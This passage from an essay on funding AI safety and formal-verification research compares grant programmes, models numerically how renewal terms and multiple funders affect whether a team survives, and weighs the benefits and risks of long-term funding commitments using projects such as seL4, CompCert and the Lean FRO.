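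Private funders have been more generous to mathematics. XTX Markets has committed $31.5 million to the AI for Math Fund, according to Renaissance Philanthropy (2025), which runs it. The fund's 2026 terms require grantees to release all their code and data (Renaissance Philanthropy, *AI for Math Fund*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation are backing a separate $15 million effort to pay mathematicians to evaluate research that AI has produced. Safety specifications need the same sort of expert scrutiny. AI companies could pay for that too, but they would then be paying the people who judge their own products.

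The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences offers safety research grants that can exceed $5 million, according to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. The grants directory Granted AI reports that Coefficient Giving expects to spend about $40 million on its call for proposals.

| Source | Total | Terms | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean FRO | Over $15 million in known gifts | One organisation, five years from mid-2023 | Becomes a foundation in about mid-2028 |
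| Alignment Project | £27 million | £50,000–£1 million per project | No similar round likely in 2026 |
| AI for Math Fund | $31.5 million | $100,000–$1 million for 12–24 months; seed grants up to $100,000 | Decisions on the 2026 round due in August 2026, so the grants end in 2027 or 2028 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Not announced | Up to $1 million, or $1–5 million and more, for one to three years | 2026 applications closed on 17 May |
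| Coefficient Giving | About $40 million | Many kinds of safety research | Rolling applications |

Funders' plans are not very stable either. The AI Safety Fund, a pool of over $10 million from AI companies and philanthropists, lost its administrator when the Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has managed the money itself since then, according to its *AI Safety Fund*. The Foresight Institute is one of the few funders to name formal verification of AI systems as a subject, but its *Request for Proposals* says that it is changing the programme's focus and will fund only a few exceptional projects in the current round.

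Grants that are both small and long are especially scarce. Myers and Tham examined about 222,000 grants to large American universities between 2000 and 2012, and fewer than 1.5% were both longer than six years and smaller than $1 million. Such a grant could support one or two people with modest pay and plenty of time, which is roughly how CompCert began.

### Ten years of renewals

Longer agreements make a team more likely to keep its funding. Suppose a core team needs money for ten years and each renewal has an 80% chance of approval. With two-year grants, the team needs four renewals, so its chance of being funded for all ten years is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With five-year agreements, it needs only one renewal, so its chance is 80%.

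Now suppose the team has two funders, each on two-year terms, and either could fund the core team alone. The team closes only if both refuse at the same renewal. If they decide independently, the probability of this at each renewal is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The chance of getting through four renewals is then 0.96⁴, or about 85%.

| Arrangement | Funded through year five | Funded through year ten | Average years funded |
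|---|---|---|---|
| One funder, two-year grants | 64% | 41% | 6.7 |
| One funder, five-year agreements | 100% | 80% | 9.0 |
| Two independent funders, two-year grants | 92% | 85% | 9.2 |

The main seL4 project took a little over four years. On these numbers, a team with one funder and two-year grants would have had a 36% chance of losing its funding before finishing.

The 85% depends above all on funders deciding independently, which is doubtful in AI safety. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes a research non-profit that raised enough to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. Its main supporters include Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund, but Schmidt Sciences also funds the AI Safety Fund. Schmidt Sciences backs the Alignment Project too, along with ARIA, Anthropic, OpenAI and Renaissance Philanthropy. If one funder's refusal made the other 50% likely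 to refuse, both would refuse 10% of the time, and the team's chance of lasting ten years would fall to 66%. If the two always made the same decision, it would fall back to 41%.

The calculation also assumes that a funder who refuses once will consider the team again two years later, or that another funder will replace it. If every refusal were final, the chance would be about 65%. Having two funders also doesn't help if both pay through the same employer and that employer closes the team, as happened to the seL4 researchers in 2021.

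The 80% renewal rate is a guess. Tham and colleagues put the success rate of applications to renew the NIH's main research grant at about 20% in a given year. More than 20% succeed eventually because researchers can reapply, but a team without savings may not last until the second attempt. At 20%, a team has about a one in 600 chance of surviving four renewals, and even with the five-year agreement it has an 80% chance of closing halfway. Funders may also be warier of a five-year renewal than a two-year one. But if they approve two-year renewals 80% of the time, the longer agreement is the worse choice only if they approve five-year renewals less than 41% of the time.

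A reserve can do the same job as a second funder. If a team has enough savings to last until it can apply again, and the second decision is independent of the first, the team fails only when both applications fail. The chance of that is again 4%, so one funder and a large enough reserve also give 85%. For a team that can find only one willing funder, a reserve is probably the cheapest protection.

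### The case against long commitments

A funder that commits to ten years of support gives up its main way of correcting a mistake, which is to stop paying. The project to build PSOS, an early secure operating system, ran for ten years without producing a proof of its code. A well-funded institute could likewise spend ten years on a definition of harm that never quite works. The people closest to the project would have built their careers on it, so they would be the slowest to admit that it had failed.

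AI progress can also make a good plan worthless. In 2026, one expert and a large number of AI agents moved the whole of CompCert to another proof assistant in six weeks. A funder who in 2021 had promised ten years of money for specialists to write proofs by hand would have done far better to keep most of it until then. Anyone who pays for a large amount of proof-writing today may regret it just as quickly.

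Researchers don't seem to value longer grants very highly either. Professors in Myers and Tham's survey would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to make it a year longer, and they cared nearly four times as much about a 1% increase in money as about a 1% increase in length. But many of them had permanent jobs, so their answers are a poor guide to what an engineer whose salary ends with the grant would want.

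A funder can address much of this by promising money to people and leaving the plan open. The Lean FRO has a five-year life but has stopped making yearly plans because its field is "changing too quickly", according to its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027. It has decided not to build a debugger, although users keep asking for one, because AI agents are already good at finding bugs. It is also taking its time over deep changes to Lean's compiler and expects to start building them only in 2027. A five-year contract with fixed deliverables might have forced it to build the debugger and rush the compiler.

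Some evidence for this approach comes from biology. In a 2011 study summarised by Myers and Tham, Azoulay and colleagues compared leading scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with others funded by the NIH. The institute's grants are larger, last longer and have fewer conditions. Its scientists were more likely to change direction, and they produced more high-impact papers and more low-impact ones, which is roughly what a funder of risky work should want. But the institute may also have been better at choosing people, so it is hard to know how much the grant terms contributed.

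Outside reviews can deal with teams that are no longer making useful progress. Inria's four-yearly reviews are a reasonable model because permanent staff keep their jobs when their team is closed. People are more likely to admit that a line of work has failed if they won't lose their salary for saying so.

Rules for when to stop funding a project are harder to get right. If NICTA had stopped every project that ran a year late, it would have ended seL4 in April 2009, about three months before the team finished. A better rule would be to stop if the team cannot explain on paper why the theorem should be true. The seL4 team could have given that explanation in 2008, but the Hyper-V team could not in 2010. For containment software, a funder could also stop paying once a company has released something equivalent.

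The answer is weakest for guarantees about a model's behaviour, where long commitments matter most. Nobody can yet explain on paper why a general-purpose model should be provably harmless, so a strict version of the rule would prevent the most original research from starting. A loose version would let a failing team continue for years. Independent reviewers could help to distinguish original research from a failing project, but the field is small, and many of the people who understand it well enough work with the applicants or advise the same group of funders.
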